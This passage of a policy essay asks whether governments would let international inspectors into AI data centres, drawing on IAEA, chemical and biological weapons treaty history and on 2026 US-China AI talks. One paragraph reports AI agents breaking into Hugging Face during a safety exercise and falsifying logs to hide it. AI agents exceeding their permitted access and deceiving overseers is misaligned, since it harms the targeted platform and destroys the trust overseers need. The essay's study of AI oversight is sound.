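Other descriptions are more accurate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) correctly separates routine inspections from special ones. It suggests that chips could automatically produce logs for inspectors, much as nuclear plants keep operating records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* is right that governments agreed on the standard model for comprehensive inspection about thirteen years after founding the IAEA. But the agency had its first safeguards rules by 1961, so the thirteen-year gap is poor evidence that inspections of any kind must take that long to begin.

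## Would states concede such access to AI data centres?

No government has publicly agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres. The history of the Additional Protocol suggests that governments would agree slowly and some would refuse. But the protocol mainly affects states without nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States and China.

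### Access after a shock

Governments widened nuclear inspection after Iraq exposed gaps in the old rules. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or alarming experimental results could have a similar effect. They cite the responses to the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that even rivals can cooperate fairly quickly when a threat is large enough.

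Iraq is a poor model for negotiating access to AI data centres, because it had just lost a war and could not block the reform. The next serious AI accident may well start in an American or Chinese company, whose government would then have to consent to inspection of its own industry.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a closer comparison because it involved the two strongest powers. They reached an agreement within a year, but it avoided inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they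 signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

AI had a smaller shock in July 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise. The agents also tried to hide this by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The IAEA Board also began with reporting after Iraq, approving a voluntary scheme in 1993 and taking four more years to agree on access. A larger AI accident might lead governments to go further, but these cases suggest that they will try exchanging information first.

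### A treaty and inspectors already in place

By 1997 the IAEA had been inspecting nuclear plants for over thirty years, and most states without nuclear weapons had already promised to declare all their nuclear material. The Additional Protocol extended that promise. AI has no such treaty or inspectorate, so negotiators would have to create a duty to declare data centres, an agency to inspect them and a right to intrusive access at the same time.

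The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that states could agree to such access. It created an international inspectorate from nothing, with both routine and challenge inspections. Uppsala University (2026) recommends a new AI organisation built on that model, particularly in how it works with industry, rather than giving the job to the IAEA. The organisation would rely first on remote monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteered. Governments would probably accept this more easily than visits. But remote data might show only that a data centre was busy, not whether it was training a forbidden model.

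The chemical negotiations took more than a decade, however. Uppsala University points out that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have not changed much. But AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods, and each revision could reopen the argument about access.

An AI agency could at least borrow some of the IAEA's techniques. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and considers how each might apply to AI. Adapting such tools could save the agency years of technical work, though it would not shorten the negotiations over who must admit inspectors.

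### The states that stay out

According to Carlson, 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities, or about 85 per cent, have accepted the protocol. This is better evidence of the protocol's appeal than the total of 138, which includes countries with nothing to inspect. But the holdouts Carlson names are Saudi Arabia, Iran, Egypt and Syria, and several of these are among the countries whose nuclear intentions have worried other governments most.

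An AI agreement might avoid this problem because it would need fewer members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. It also notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The paper suggests selling advanced chips only to countries that accept international oversight. That would be a stronger version of the condition the United States set for the Emirates' reactors, because a country refused chips would have far fewer other suppliers.

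This pressure would work best on the countries that matter least to the agreement. The United States is home to the leading chip designer, so nobody could easily deny it chips. China already faces American restrictions and is developing its own chips. The small number of states also makes each refusal more damaging. The IAEA can work in 138 countries without Brazil's consent, but an AI agreement without China would probably be worthless to the United States, as would one without the United States to China.

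The number of states with large data centres could also change. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, and that it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Later that week President Trump said he would forbid American companies to build AI data centres abroad and heavily tax any that did, according to 444's *Trump megtiltja az amerikai cégeknek, hogy külföldön építsenek adatközpontokat* (2026). He gave few details. If he carried this out, fewer governments might have large sites to open to inspectors, at least for a while.

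An agreement between two countries would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would then have to bring in other governments, some with the same reasons to refuse as Brazil or Egypt.

### Unequal duties

Brazil and Egypt have for decades cited the inequality of the nuclear treaty in arguing against the protocol. Other governments could make a similar complaint about an AI agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits on training would also apply to the United States and China. But those two countries would control the council that enforces the limits, and countries with no leading AI company would give up their chance to develop one.

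Such complaints probably do not decide whether a state accepts a protocol. Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa have also long criticised the nuclear-weapon states for keeping their arsenals, yet all three have protocols in force. The complaints seem to matter most when a government has another reason to refuse, such as Brazil's centrifuges or Egypt's dispute with Israel. A fairer AI agreement would remove a respectable argument for refusing, but such governments might still not consent.

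Equal rules for the United States and China would also have unequal effects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Daley explains that this could prevent a deal, because a government that expects its lead to last has little reason to accept even monitoring, which would warn its rival. A government that is behind would welcome the warning. Both would gain from monitoring only if each thought that the race would continue and that neither could turn a small lead into permanent dominance. Governments with Additional Protocols did not face this choice in the same way, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already committed them not to build nuclear weapons.

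### Industrial secrets

States with something to hide from competitors have tended to offer inspectors less access than the inspectors requested. Brazil covered its centrifuges at Resende and, like Argentina, points to the two countries' inspections of each other. Saudi Arabia obtained a narrower agreement instead of the protocol. A government with a valuable AI industry might similarly let inspectors count its chips but not read any code.

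Germany and Japan resisted the new measures most in 1995, but both accepted the protocol once it included "managed access" rules to protect companies' secrets. In most countries, concerns about industrial secrecy changed the terms of access but did not prevent it. AI companies might also worry less about their secrets if engineers can build automated checks that reveal only whether a training run followed the rules.

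Daley is less optimistic. He draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also expose the other's weaknesses. He thinks AI will make this worse. If a company gives inspectors detailed records of how its chips are used, better analytical software would help them spot a forbidden run, but it could also help them infer how the company trains its models. If the company gives them less detail, doubts remain, which politicians who oppose the agreement can use to demand more access.

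Daley illustrates the problem with a fairly modest agreement. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and companies would keep records that would show any tampering. A joint secretariat would ask for managed access only if it had evidence of a violation. In the weakest version, which Daley calls reciprocal warning, neither side would have to limit its AI development. This seems easier to concede than the permanent monitoring in the draft treaty, but Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both governments would want such a deal.

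### Inspecting the United States and China

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so IAEA inspectors do not check whether either is limiting its arsenal. China's protocol gives inspectors no complementary access, and the American one excludes whatever the government considers important to national security. Their protocols are therefore almost no evidence that they would open their own AI projects to inspection.

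Panda and McKeon (2026) say in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA inspects a country to check whether its civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's compliance with limits they have both accepted. An agreement between the United States and China would look more like arms control.

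The arms control record gives some reason to think states would. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Panda and McKeon call the treaty's verification "extremely intrusive". Each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to thirteen years. The United States thus let its main rival's inspectors monitor a plant owned by a private company, Hercules, in Magna, Utah.

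But those inspectors were looking for missiles too big to fit in a car, and chips are much easier to carry away. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, on-site inspections under treaties limiting the superpowers' weapons mostly involved simple measurements. Counting chips at a data centre would be a similar task, but examining a company's training code would be far more intrusive. China has less experience of this kind of inspection, because it was not a party to the 1987 treaty or to the later treaties that limited American and Russian long-range weapons.

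Panda and McKeon think political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and expect the same with AI. They want technical work to continue even while an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts.

### Private companies and the Biological Weapons Convention

Companies own most of the data centres that inspectors would want to enter. The American government would therefore have to persuade or compel those companies to admit inspectors, as it had to arrange access for its nuclear protocol.

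The United States has turned down international inspections before, partly to protect an industry. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have made states declare certain laboratories and factories and accept occasional visits to them. PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies, opposed routine visits. The companies feared that visitors might learn their production methods or take samples of valuable microbes, and that an unfounded suspicion could ruin a company's reputation.

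In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The government also had its own reasons to oppose the protocol. It wanted to protect its research on defences against biological weapons, and it doubted that the visits would catch a determined cheater, since much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. So we cannot tell whether the drug companies alone could have stopped the protocol. But their objections and the government's supported each other, and the same could happen with AI, because leading developers sell their models to the armed forces as well as to ordinary customers. Inspectors of AI data centres would also have trouble telling permitted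 work from forbidden work, since the same chips can run an approved model or train a banned one.

American chemical companies helped negotiators work out the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to approve the treaty. One reason was that the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies would have lost exports if the United States had not joined. Drug companies had no comparable reason to support biological inspections. AI companies in many countries might accept inspectors in return for a secure supply of chips, but that offer would mean less to American companies, which can usually buy chips at home.

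### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the United States nor China has proposed anything close to inspection. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but he presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology, not to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres.

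In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the quoted passages are otherwise nearly identical. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

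Even the incident channel will need new rules in both countries. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. VOA also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who thinks September's results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

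On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him saying he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

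Bessent then announced a more specific understanding between Trump and Xi, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A promise about military decisions would be even harder to verify than a limit on chips, because an inspector would need to know how each country's armed forces give orders.

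These statements do not rule out further cooperation. Exchanging methods for testing models could give both sides the common technical language they would need before negotiating inspections. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But both governments still treat AI mainly as a competition, and the new American chip rule took effect the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

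### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have offered more openness than their governments. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which criticises the nuclear comparison, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the IAEA as a model for an international AI institution. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have also called for a regulatory agency on the IAEA's scale.

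In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

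Companies made no comparable offer in the biological weapons talks. This offer weakens the assumption that industry will always resist outsiders, though admitting an evaluator the company has accepted is much easier than admitting an inspector from a rival country.

A company that makes a voluntary pledge can dispute what it covers or withdraw it, just as Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. A treaty would bind the government, which would have to make every company with a large data centre comply, including those that had pledged nothing. If inspectors were refused access, other governments could treat the refusal as a violation. Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI would also have no right to search for secret data centres elsewhere, and China would have little reason to rely on their findings.

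Embedded evaluators could still make a later treaty easier to negotiate. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies volunteer for pilot programmes, because many verification methods have never been tested under realistic conditions. The IAEA's field trials of environmental sampling served a similar purpose before the protocol talks. Evaluators working inside an AI company could find out how much of the company's chip time outsiders can account for, how often outsiders need to see the code, and which checks interrupt the company's work.
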